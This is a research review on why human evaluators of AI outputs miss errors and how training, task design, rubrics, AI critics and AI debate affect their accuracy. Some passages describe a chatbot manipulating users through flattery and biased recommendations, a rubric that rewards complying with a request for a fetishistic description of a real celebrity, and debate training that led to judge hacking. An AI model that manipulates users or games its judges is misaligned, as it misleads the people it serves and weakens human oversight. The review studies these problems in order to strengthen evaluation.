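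Experts may also agree much more about mistakes in a finished study than about which of two plausible proposals is better. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. The share of errors the second team missed would show how much protection expert review provides, at least against the kinds of error the first team thought to hide.

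## Which kinds of teaching and rater training correct a wrong assumption?

If reviewers miss errors because of a false belief, a developer could try to correct it. The simplest way is to state the truth, for instance by telling the bridge engineer that AI systems sometimes get easy sums wrong. But Chinn and Brewer's work showed that people can accept a fact and keep the theory it contradicts, so teachers and personnel psychologists have looked for more effective methods. Most of their trials concern school science or ratings of people at work, and very few concern AI.

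### Stating the mistake and refuting it

In a refutation text, the writer states a common misconception, says it is wrong, and explains the correct idea. One for the bridge engineer might read: "Many reviewers believe an AI system that can solve difficult equations won't make mistakes in simple addition. This is false. Even the best models sometimes fail questions that people find easy, so the sums need checking too." An ordinary textbook passage would contain only the last sentence.

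*Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and Kucera, 2022) uses the Knowledge Revision Components framework to explain how refutation text works. On this theory, people never erase what they have learned, and reading can bring it back to mind. If readers meet the correct idea while the old one is in mind, they can compare the two and link them in memory. The ideas then compete, and the reader has revised the belief when the correct idea comes to mind more readily than the old one. A reader who meets only the correct idea may never notice that it conflicts with what they already think.

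Schroeder and Kucera combined 44 comparisons of refutation texts with other materials on the same subject, covering 3,869 participants. The average benefit of refutation texts was 0.41 in Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical reader of a refutation text did better than about 66 percent of the comparison group. Comparisons from dissertations averaged only 0.11, so journals may favor successful trials. When Schroeder and Kucera adjusted for studies that might be missing, g fell to 0.28, which places the typical reader above about 61 percent of the comparison group.

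Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024), in *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*, searched more widely and registered their plan in advance. They found a similar figure, 0.37, across 76 published and unpublished studies with 10,265 participants.

The benefit seems to last for at least a few weeks. Schroeder and Kucera found an average benefit of 0.39 on tests taken the same day and 0.43 on tests taken eight days to a month later. Only two comparisons tested people after more than a month, and these averaged 0.56. Different studies used different delays, so the higher averages don't show that anyone's benefit grew over time.

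It is harder to predict when a refutation text will work. Danielson and colleagues' 95 percent prediction range for the effect in a new study runs from −0.53, a clear harm, to 1.26. They examined 26 features of the texts, readers and experiments, and none explained why some studies found larger effects than others. It is also unclear whether the texts work best for people who hold the misconception, because most of the studies that Schroeder and Kucera collected didn't classify how much readers already knew.

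These averages also don't show that readers gave up the assumption behind a mistake. Danielson and colleagues distinguish correcting a single belief from restructuring what a person knows. Someone who learns that a whale's tail lies flat, unlike a fish's, has corrected a detail but may still think of whales as fish. Similarly, the engineer could learn to check the system's sums but still trust it to convert units.

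The method also works in video, where viewers can't easily look back and compare the two ideas. In *Saying the wrong thing*, Muller, Bewes and colleagues (2008) gave first-year physics students a 26-question test on Newton's laws, showed each one of four videos chosen at random, and tested them again. The first video was a seven-minute lecture. The second added interesting facts that weren't on the test. The third added common misconceptions, such as the idea that a ball thrown upward still carries a force from the hand, and explained why they were wrong. In the fourth, a student voiced the same misconceptions and worked through them with a tutor's help.

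On average, students answered 1.8 more questions correctly after the lecture, 2.4 more after the version with extra facts, 4.4 more after the refutation and 4.8 more after the dialogue. Muller and colleagues report effect sizes of 0.79 for the refutation and 0.83 for the dialogue, compared with the lecture. But both of those videos were longer than the lecture. Compared with the extra-facts version, which was as long as the dialogue, the same data give effect sizes of about 0.5 for the refutation and 0.6 for the dialogue.

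The students took the second test right after the video, so the trial can't show how long the gain lasted. The researchers also excluded nearly half of the 678 students who took part, many because they hadn't finished or had watched more than one video. This could have left more diligent students in some groups than in others. Hearing the misconceptions didn't significantly help the most advanced students, but it didn't hurt them either. If the same is true of evaluators, an employer could show everyone the same refutation without first finding out who needs it.

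### Predicting and explaining

A teacher can also let learners discover the conflict for themselves. *Classroom Demonstrations* (Crouch, Fagen and colleagues, 2004) describes a study of seven physics demonstrations for premedical students at Harvard. Some groups just watched and heard the explanation, some predicted the outcome first, some also discussed it with classmates, and some saw no demonstration. The groups switched roles from week to week. At the end of the semester, the students predicted and explained the outcomes of the same seven situations.

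| What students had done | Correct outcome | Correct explanation | Class time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 61% | 22% | None |
| Watched | 70% | 24% | 11 minutes |
| Predicted, then watched | 77% | 30% | 13 minutes |
| Predicted, watched and discussed | 82% | 32% | 21 minutes |

Just watching a demonstration hardly improved students' explanations. Students who predicted the outcome first did significantly better on both measures than those who saw no demonstration, and this took two minutes longer than just watching. It is less certain that they did better than students who just watched, since a rough calculation suggests that the gaps of 7 and 6 points could be due to chance. The 12-point gap in correct outcomes between students who discussed the demonstration and those who just watched is probably not due to chance.

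These results fit Miller and colleagues' later finding that students observe a demonstration more accurately if they predict its outcome first. But about two-thirds of the explanations were wrong or incomplete even after discussion, and the test used the same situations as the demonstrations, so it didn't measure whether students could apply the ideas elsewhere. Predicting also helps only if learners find out what happened, so an evaluator who predicts that a sum will be right but doesn't add it up learns nothing from the prediction.

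Asking people to explain what they see helps only in some conditions. In *Explaining increases belief revision in the face of (many) anomalies*, Williams, Walker and Lombrozo (2012) asked 275 adults to work out how a university ranked students from different courses. The university ranked them by how many average deviations they scored above their class average, where the average deviation is the typical distance between a student's mark and that average. A student who gets 90 in a class with an average of 80 and an average deviation of 10 is one deviation above average. A student who gets 74 in a class with an average of 70 and an average deviation of 2 is two deviations above average, and so ranks higher. Most people would expect the opposite, because the first student has the higher mark and beat the class average by more points.

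Each participant studied five ranked pairs, of which either one or four contradicted the intuitive rules. Some participants had to explain each ranking, while the rest wrote down whatever they were thinking.

When four pairs contradicted the old rule, people who explained the rankings improved more on a test with new pairs than people who wrote down their thoughts. When only one pair did, those who explained improved slightly less, but the difference wasn't significant. The number of contradictory pairs made no significant difference to people who weren't asked to explain. Williams and colleagues suggest that someone explaining a single odd case may dismiss it, perhaps as a clerical error, whereas several odd cases show the limits of the old rule and prompt a search for a better one. Participants took the test immediately, and it used the same ranking system, so the experiment measured only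 short-term learning of one rule.

Justifying a mistaken belief may even entrench it. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis covering 6,878 people, reports that when people had come up with reasons to support misinformation, it persisted more strongly and corrections worked less well. An employer who asks evaluators to justify a verdict before showing them the right answer could therefore make a wrong verdict harder to correct.

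Evaluators usually see few cases that contradict a wrong assumption. If a system gets one sum in twenty wrong, a reviewer who checks five sums has a 77 percent chance of finding no errors and will almost never find four errors. A trainer could collect wrong totals from thousands of calculations and ask evaluators to explain a set in which most totals are wrong. But this training may lead evaluators to expect too many errors and reject good work, so the trainer should also tell them how often the system actually makes errors.

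### Giving raters a shared standard

Employers have long trained managers and assessors to rate other people's work, and much of the early training warned them about typical errors. One is halo, in which an overall impression influences the ratings of separate qualities. For example, Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers reported more factual errors in irrelevant answers. Another error is leniency, or rating everyone too high.

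Warnings about rating errors can change ratings without making them more accurate. In *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, Borman (1979) found that training reduced halo (giving a person similar scores on different qualities) in ratings of videotaped performances, though not equally for the two jobs he studied, and didn't improve accuracy. Some people really are good at everything they're rated on, and a rater who has learned to avoid similar scores may invent differences between their qualities. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, a meta-analysis of ten studies with 1,096 participants, found an average correlation of only 0.05 between measures of rating errors and measures of accuracy. Similarly, an evaluator told that people overrate long answers could start marking down every long answer, including those that need the length.

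Frame-of-reference training aims to get all raters to judge by the same theory of good performance, rather than teaching them to recognize bad rating. In a typical session of about 45 minutes, a trainer defines each quality to be rated and describes how people behave at different levels of it. The raters then score a practice video and compare their scores, and the trainer explains what score the performance should have received. *Workplace-based assessment*, a study of how doctors' supervisors judge trainees, suggests that other rater training often disappoints because it teaches raters to use a form and ignores the theories of performance they already have.

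A developer could use the same procedure for AI outputs. The practice item might be the bridge calculation with four correct pages and a wrong total. An evaluator who gave it 7 out of 10 for correctness would learn that it deserved a 4, see the faulty sum, and discuss why good derivations had made the total seem correct. The next item could have an error somewhere else, so that evaluators don't conclude that only sums need checking.

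Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, compared error warnings, frame-of-reference training and two other methods in a meta-analysis. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, updated it with more than four times as many studies and confirmed that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy. The gains varied by type of accuracy, and one of the largest was in differential accuracy, which is roughly how well a rater's scores put people in the right order on each quality. This is encouraging for AI evaluation because a preference label also records an order rather than a level, although these studies involved ratings of people.

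Training people to observe more carefully, for example by taking notes on specific behaviors, may also help. *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* cites Woehr and Huffcutt's estimates that this method has an effect of 0.77 on rating accuracy and 0.49 on observation accuracy. It also notes that there is little research on the method and that one study was inconclusive. In *Frame of reference rater training issues* (2003), raters with frame-of-reference training recalled more behaviors, but the quality of their recall improved only when they had observation training too.

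Practice may be an essential part of the training. *Rater training*, an experiment that separated the components of frame-of-reference training, reports that repeated practice ratings improved accuracy compared with a carefully designed control group. An employer who gives evaluators a guideline but no practice items may therefore be leaving out an effective part of the training.

There is some evidence that the effect lasts two weeks. The 2003 experiment found better accuracy after that delay, and *Retention of Assessment Center Rater Training* (2016) tested raters immediately and again after two weeks without using the training. Trained raters were closer to experts than the control group was, both in their scores and in their understanding of how the qualities fit together. Two weeks is short for someone who labels data all year. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical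 examinations*, a review of training for people who examine medical students, found no study of refresher courses, even though many institutions require them.

Frame-of-reference training, like refutation texts, can make judgments worse if the teacher is wrong. Suppose ten evaluators score the bridge calculation, and their errors are independent, average zero and have a typical size of 2 points. The expected squared error of their average score is 2²/10, or 0.4. A trainer who has never thought of checking sums then teaches them all that such a calculation deserves a 7, which is 3 points off. Their scores now differ from 7 by only about 1 point each, so they agree more closely than before, but the expected squared error of their average rises to 3² + 1/10, or 9.1.

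Trainers in personnel psychology take their target scores from experts who watch a performance independently and then agree on a score. For a bridge calculation, a developer can set a better target by working out the right answer. Baig and colleagues found that experienced researchers barely agreed on AI safety proposals, so there may be no defensible target to teach for those.

### Training people to question their own conclusions

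Frame-of-reference training covers one kind of work at a time, but psychologists have also tried to teach habits of thought that would protect people from bias in any judgment. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies of whether it deters murder, one supporting each side. People usually find the study that supports their view more convincing, and telling participants to be fair and unbiased didn't prevent this. But the bias largely disappeared when the researchers told participants to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had pointed the other way.

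As with rater training, a warning against bias did little, and a specific procedure, considering the opposite, did much more. The bridge engineer could ask, "Would I find these four pages reassuring about the total if I already knew that the total was wrong?" The pages would look the same whether or not the total was right, so they are weak evidence about it. But the engineer has to think of asking about the total. Considering the opposite helps people weigh evidence fairly between two possibilities they have in mind, but it doesn't help with an explanation they have never considered, which was the harder problem in the Bayesian examples.

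Carey Morewedge and colleagues tested longer training in two experiments published in 2015. Participants played a computer game or watched a video that explained several biases. The game also gave players practice and feedback on their decisions. The biases included confirmation bias and social projection, the assumption that other people think as we do. In both experiments, the game reduced biased answers by more than 30 percent immediately and by more than 20 percent at least two months later. This is better evidence of lasting effects than exists for most rater training, but the follow-up tests measured the same biases that the training had taught people to recognize.

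In a 2019 study of 290 graduate students, Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge tested whether the effect of the training game carried over to a business case modeled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The students didn't know that the case would be used to measure confirmation bias. Those who had already played the game were less likely to choose the solution that confirmed the case's initial hypothesis. The timetable, not a random draw, determined who trained first, and the results from one case don't establish how widely the habit carries over to other decisions. Solving the case is still a much more demanding test than a quiz about biases.

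Training of this kind might have helped Recchia and colleagues' freelancers look for evidence against GPT-4's answers. It seems less likely to correct human projection, because the social projection lessons concerned other people. Someone who has learned that others don't share their tastes could still believe that sums they find easy are also easy for an AI system.

### Attempts to change beliefs about AI

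No published trial appears to have taught evaluators where a current AI system fails and then measured whether their preference labels became more accurate on new outputs. The existing experiments test parts of that process.

Feedback can correct a belief about a system's overall performance, as it largely did in the trivia experiment by Kelly, Kumar and colleagues. It worked less well on beliefs about which tasks suit the system. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, about a third of the people who dealt with the humanlike "Morgan" still gave it every problem after seeing 60 results one at a time. They might have learned more from a table of the system's scores on each set of problems, as the seaweed farmers did from sorted results, but the experiment didn't include one.

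A general warning doesn't seem to be enough. Recchia and colleagues told all their participants that GPT-4 was sometimes wrong, and the participants still became more confident in its errors. Because everyone got the warning, the experiment can't show whether it helped. The warning also didn't indicate which answers to doubt, and "sometimes wrong" fits nearly any theory of when a system fails.

Some researchers worry that describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks" or "wants", gives the public false ideas about it. In a 2026 experiment with 815 people, participants read passages about language models or recommendation systems, written either with or without such language. The wording made no substantial difference to how their perceptions of AI changed. People who read a text that explicitly discussed the dangers of AI did change their views, so the survey could detect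 a change.

The result doesn't rule out that reading such language for years has an effect. But it suggests that removing words like "thinks" from evaluators' instructions probably won't correct their assumptions, and that a direct statement about what AI systems do has a better chance. We would expect the same from the refutation studies. However, the participants only reported their opinions, and someone who rates AI as more dangerous on a survey might still approve the bridge calculation without checking the total.

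A useful trial would randomly assign evaluators to a refutation text, frame-of-reference training or an equally long course on something else. It would test them several weeks later on faults that none of the three had mentioned. It should also measure how often they reject sound answers, because evaluators who had become suspicious of everything would catch more faults too.

Training about AI also goes out of date in a way that physics teaching doesn't, because a developer may fix a weakness such as poor arithmetic in a model's next version. An evaluator who had learned in 2023 to look for arithmetic errors would have been poorly prepared for *Humanity's First Exam* in 2026, where most of the errors involved images. Refutations that name a particular weakness therefore need to state the model and date, and someone has to recheck them whenever the model changes. A more general lesson, such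 as "easy for people doesn't mean easy for the system", should stay true for longer, but it gives evaluators less idea of where to look.

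## Which changes to the evaluation task reduce the errors?

An employer can also change the task so that evaluators' wrong beliefs do less damage, without trying to correct those beliefs. The bridge engineer may still trust the system's sums, but if the engineer has to enter a total on the review form before seeing the system's, they will add the three weights, get 800, and notice that the system's total is 790. This kind of change works from the first day and doesn't depend on evaluators remembering their training.

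### Correcting labels that an AI system suggests

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested three such changes with 2,784 people in the United States. For each of ten tables from company reports, participants checked a greenhouse gas figure that had supposedly come from an AI system. The researchers had prepared the figures and knew which were wrong. They randomly varied whether participants had to correct the figures they rejected, whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, and whether the most accurate 10 percent of participants would earn a bonus. They then measured accuracy on the other seven figures, four of which were wrong.

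Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion made fewer rejections. They missed more errors, as one would expect if people avoid extra work, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68 percent versus 66), but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and time on the task. Some people may have discovered that a figure was right while looking for a replacement. The requirement is therefore a bad idea mainly where missed errors do more harm than false alarms. In that case, Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the labels and another correct the rejected ones, so that rejecting a label doesn't create extra work for the person judging it.

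The first three figures had no clear effect on later judgments. Three may be too few to create trust or suspicion. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which readers saw ten correct AI suggestions before the first wrong one. Since every reader started that way, the experiment can't show how much the correct suggestions contributed to their later mistakes.

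Participants' attitudes toward AI mattered more than any of the three changes. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with less favorable views were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct figures. This is a correlation, and suspicious people had an advantage because more than half of the seven figures were wrong. With a system that gets one answer in twenty wrong, the same suspicion could lower accuracy.

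### Paying for accuracy

The bonus made no meaningful difference. Participants were paid £1.95 for the task, and the top 10 percent received another £0.75, an average of 7.5 pence per participant. Beck and colleagues suggest the bonus may have been too small, or that people were already doing their best at a difficult task. The larger payments that Recchia and colleagues offered didn't stop people from becoming more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers either.

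*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats checking as a choice in which people weigh the effort against the benefit. Higher pay should therefore lead to more checking, and *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on wrong AI advice when checking is more worthwhile. But people act on the benefit they expect, so payment works least well when they wrongly believe there is nothing to find. Suppose an employer pays reviewers $20 for each wrong total they find, and one total in twenty is wrong. Checking a total is then worth a dollar on average. A reviewer who thinks only one total in a thousand is wrong will value the check at two cents and may not bother.

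Paying people for accuracy may not make them more willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with access to AI advice are less likely to decline to answer, even when the advice is wrong and they earn money for accuracy. If an employer adds an "unsure" button, evaluators may not press it when they should.

### Answering before seeing the AI system's answer

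Asking people to commit to an answer first is one kind of cognitive forcing function, a design that interrupts a quick decision to make people think. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" do this. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in three-quarters of the meals.

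Some participants saw the system's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. These three forcing designs produced similar results, so the table combines them. The last column is a rough calculation from the other two.

| | Found the right ingredient, all meals | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right |
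|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | about 40% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% | about 72% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% | about 67% |

The forcing designs helped people resist wrong suggestions, but people with no AI help still did much better on those meals. Participants seem to have gained 19 points of accuracy when the system was wrong and lost about 5 when it was right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. At those rates, forcing raises accuracy only if the system is wrong more than about 21 percent of the time. With a system that is wrong 5 percent of the time, it would lower accuracy by almost 4 points. The 5-point loss is only an estimate, and an employer who hires people to catch errors may accept some loss elsewhere. But the calculation suggests that forcing becomes less worthwhile as systems improve, unless the remaining errors are especially serious.

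Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex than the immediate suggestion (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They rated the forcing designs only slightly lower on trust and preference, and those differences could be due to chance. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more from these designs on the full task, which also included choosing a good replacement.

In a later trial that compared the two orders directly, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) gave 70 physicians difficult cases and a specially instructed version of GPT-4. One group could use it from the start, and the other had to write down their own assessments first. The first group scored 85 percent and the second 82, a difference that could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the first group did better by 8.9 points. The system alone scored nearly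 90 percent, so physicians in this trial had more to gain from accepting its advice than from resisting it.

Answering first added about a minute to the roughly ten and a half minutes physicians otherwise spent on each case. That difference wasn't significant, but it grew to a minute and a half and became significant when the researchers left out six physicians who hadn't followed the procedure. Nearly all the physicians in both groups said they would use the tool in their daily work, so answering first doesn't seem to have discouraged them.

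People who write down their own answer before seeing an AI's may still abandon it. Recchia and colleagues' participants answered first, yet many moved toward GPT-4's mistakes. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians also answered first. After a misleading AI response, their second answers were often no better and sometimes worse, and seeing the system's reasoning didn't help.

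The procedure may also do little for later work without the AI system. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which 552 adults practiced checking health claims. Some saw the AI system's answer first, while others began with the evidence and committed to a judgment. About eight days later, 474 of them judged new claims without AI help. The group that had started with the evidence did no better, and the estimated difference slightly favored the group that had seen the answer first. The system was always right during practice, so the experiment doesn't show which group would have caught more of its errors.

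The kind of answer evaluators must give also affects what they check. An engineer who must write down the total will add the column, whereas one who only has to write "sound" or "unsound" can approve the work after reading the four pages of derivations, without checking the sum. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested more open-ended questions. In the study, 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, three of which contained a planted fault. Before giving feedback, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind steps in the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some did both.

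None of these groups gave significantly more accurate feedback than people who were asked no such questions. The group that identified assumptions had the highest raw accuracy, but it did worse than the group with no questions after the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks and participants. Ghosh and colleagues recommend questions about assumptions because they led to less overreliance than the what-if questions. This is weak support, because the what-if group had the highest overreliance of any group.

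Committing to methods or criteria before seeing a result can also keep a reviewer from being swayed by it. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes AI-run social science in which a researcher approves the methods before seeing the estimates they produce. A safety auditor could similarly decide which result would count as a failure before running a test. The paper didn't measure how its reviewers behaved, so it doesn't show that the procedure improves their judgment.

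Rewording an AI system's advice can reduce errors without adding a step to the task. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health emergency. When a biased AI system recommended a response, participants called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same kind of system only flagged a feature of the case, without recommending anything, their decisions stayed unbiased. An employer would still need to check that evaluators don't ignore useful flags along with misleading ones.

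### Rubrics and the assumptions of their authors

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging an answer. The criteria for the bridge calculation might be whether the loads are correct, whether the units are consistent, and whether the total equals the sum of the three weights. The last criterion would make the engineer add the column, even if the engineer still believed that AI systems get sums right. But if the rubric's author shares that belief and leaves the criterion out, every evaluator who follows the rubric will skip the sum.

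In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters who writes a rubric. They collected 1,147 pairs of AI answers, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. For each request, experts wrote a rubric, a short list of yes-or-no questions, without seeing the answers, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to an answer they liked. Two experienced annotators then judged 100 of the pairs. They chose the better answer 92 percent of the time with the experts' rubrics and 61 percent of the time with rubrics written by Google's Gemini model, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

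In one case, a user asked for a fetishistic description of a real celebrity's body. The experts' rubric tested whether the answer refused. An AI-written rubric tested whether the answer included the details the user wanted, so a rater who followed it would reject a refusal and approve the description, even if they knew better.

The comparison had no group that judged without a rubric, so it doesn't show whether the AI-written rubrics were harmful or merely useless. Two raters are also very few. The 92 percent shows how well good criteria can work when their writers know what a good answer requires, and it is less certain that they know this for a safety audit than for most everyday requests.

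Zhang and colleagues report the accuracy of these judgments but not how often the two annotators agreed. Many employers have only the agreement rate, because they don't know the right answers. Suppose evaluators compare 100 pairs of bridge calculations. In 60 pairs, one answer has a better derivation. In the other 40, the derivations are equally good, and only one total is right. Without a rubric, each evaluator independently picks the better answer 70 percent of the time. A rubric that covers derivations in detail raises this to 95 percent for the first 60 pairs. If the rubric omits the total and rewards neat presentation, and the answers with wrong totals happen to be neater, accuracy on the other 40 may drop to 5 percent.

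| | Right on the 60 pairs | Right on the 40 pairs | Overall accuracy | Two evaluators agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 70% | 70% | 70% | 58% |
| Rubric that omits the total | 95% | 5% | 59% | 90.5% |
| Rubric that includes the total | 95% | 95% | 95% | 90.5% |

Agreement is again p² + (1 − p)², calculated for each group of pairs. It rises from 58 to 90.5 percent with either rubric, although one lowers accuracy by 11 points and the other raises it by 25. An employer who sees only agreement can't tell which rubric improved accuracy. Frame-of-reference training can also raise agreement while lowering accuracy when the trainer is wrong. AI suggestions carry the same risk. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement can overstate label quality when every annotator has seen the same suggestion.

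### Critiques written by AI systems

An AI system can also point out possible faults for a human reviewer to check. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes training a model, CriticGPT, to criticize AI-written code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63 percent of cases, and the models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless".

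But the critics sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so the people helped mainly by filtering out false alarms.

That filtering is important when most of the work is sound. Suppose 10 of 100 programs are faulty, and a critic judges both faulty and sound programs correctly 80 percent of the time. It will flag 8 faulty programs and 18 sound ones, so fewer than a third of its warnings will be right. A reviewer who accepts every verdict will judge 80 programs correctly, while one who approves every program will judge 90 correctly but miss all 10 faulty ones. The critic is therefore much more useful to a reviewer who can tell real bugs from imaginary ones than to someone who can't read the code.

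In a more recent trial by Everett and colleagues, the physicians who answered first then received a summary that compared their assessment with the AI system's and criticized both. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The researchers had instructed the system to analyze each case before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the answer influenced its analysis. A critic that has seen an evaluator's verdict may repeat the evaluator's mistake, and the evaluator may then take the agreement as confirmation.

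*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings about manipulation in an experiment where 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used tactics such as flattery and biased recommendations. In one group, where a second AI model displayed a warning when it detected such a tactic, participants followed the chatbot's manipulative recommendations 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 71.7 percent without warnings. Another group also had to write a reply to each warning, a form of cognitive forcing, and showed no detectable benefit. With 30 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

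The second model's judgments matched the researchers' script about 80 percent of the time during the experiment, down from 92 percent in earlier tests, so it missed some manipulation or raised some false alarms. The participants who benefited from the warnings didn't report noticing more manipulation than others did. They may have followed the second model instead of examining the chatbot's advice themselves. If so, a mistaken warning could mislead them just as easily.

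AI-written help can also misdirect attention, as GPT-4's research questions did for participants in Recchia and colleagues' study. A critique such as "the three weights add up to 800, not 790" is easier to use because it identifies a specific error that the engineer can confirm in seconds.

### Test items with known answers

Employers can plant errors to measure how often evaluators miss them. An employer might put a bridge calculation with a wrong total into every twentieth review, record who catches it, and tell those who don't what they missed. This gives evaluators prompt and certain feedback, which is rarely possible for ordinary items. As with the trivia players who learned their true scores, the feedback could correct an evaluator's general impression of a system. It is less clear how much it improves judgments of faults unlike the planted ones.

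Planting errors in a task tests only how well evaluators catch the kinds of mistake its designers thought of. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. When spotting an error required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, they caught only 31 percent.

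Suppose an employer plants only swapped digits and finds that evaluators catch 82 percent. The real work contains 100 errors of that kind and 100 that involve the rules. Evaluators catch 82 of the first and 31 of the second, or 113 in all. Assuming that these are 82 percent of the total, the employer estimates that there were about 138 errors and that evaluators missed 25. They actually missed 87, and planting more swapped digits wouldn't correct the estimate.

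Evaluators may also learn to recognize the planted items. If the wrong totals are always round numbers, people will catch them without getting better at checking sums. An employer should also plant correct items and count how often evaluators flag them, to check whether the planted errors make evaluators too suspicious.

User complaints can reveal faults that nobody in the company had imagined. The company can also choose a few ordinary answers at random and have specialists check every part of them, including the parts that everyone considers safe. This is slow and expensive, but a specialist who adds up every column will find a wrong total even if no one suspected that the system could get a sum wrong. The company can then plant similar errors and see how many the regular evaluators catch.

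## Does hearing two AI systems argue correct a judge's beliefs?

Hiring a specialist to check every column is expensive, and for some questions no specialist knows enough. Debate instead uses a second AI system to find faults in the first one's answer. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. Two equally capable systems defend opposing answers and reply to each other over several turns, and then a judge picks the winner. Developers train the systems to win this zero-sum game.

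Suppose one system defends the bridge calculation and the other says the total is wrong. The second can point to the three weights, which the judge can add up in seconds without reading the four pages. To keep defending 790 tonnes, the first would have to make another false claim, perhaps that the heaviest part weighs 375 tonnes, and its opponent could then point to the line listing it as 385. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) describe the hope that people who can't judge an answer directly may be able to judge a debate that narrows to claims they can check. If false claims are harder to defend against an opponent than true ones, training systems to win should also make them more honest. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) add, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves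 Judge Accuracy*, that this requires systems to get better at refuting arguments as they get better at making them.

The judge still has to assess the final claim, however short it is, and a wrong assumption can decide the outcome. Suppose two systems debate whether an AI tool is accurate enough for everyday use. One cites the tool's 90 percent success rate in testing. The other replies that users will bring many more trap items than the test contained. A judge who believes that the success rate is the same for every item will find this correct reply irrelevant.

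Even a judge who weighs the arguments properly may start too far from the truth for a debate to correct them. If the debate triples the odds of the true answer, a judge who gave that answer a 50 percent chance ends at 75 percent, while one who gave it a 10 percent chance ends at 25 percent and still picks the wrong answer.

### Judges who start out right or wrong

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes five experiments by Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues, with 507 participants. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Participants first chose between a true and a false general statement, such as whether or not people have built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. The correct and mistaken groups were usually similar in size, and when they weren't, the researchers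 randomly removed responses from the larger one. They balanced the groups because the share of participants who start out mistaken limits how much the sample as a whole can improve or get worse.

Participants then chose between two more specific statements. One was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The other was that the government funded exploratory research and gave up because such flights weren't viable. The second statement is false, but it fits the belief that supersonic aircraft never worked. Participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in which each copy had three turns of at most 100 words, and chose between the statements again. Each participant read only one debate, and the debaters didn't know what the participant believed.

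| | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, correct general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, incorrect general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate, everyone | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, everyone | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The overall rise in accuracy after a debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028), though neither camp's rise is significant alone. Nineteen people switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. If people had simply guessed again, about half of the 38 who were right at first would have switched, but only four did.

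Participants with the incorrect general belief improved most, but more than half of them still chose the wrong statement. With 92 participants, the 95 percent confidence interval around the final 57.6 percent is roughly 47 to 68 percent. The experiment is better evidence that debate corrects some mistakes than that it makes people reliable judges of these questions.

In the consultancy experiment, one copy of Claude argued for a statement the researchers assigned, which was false half the time, and participants could question Claude. Their accuracy didn't improve, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with 58 to 68 after a debate.

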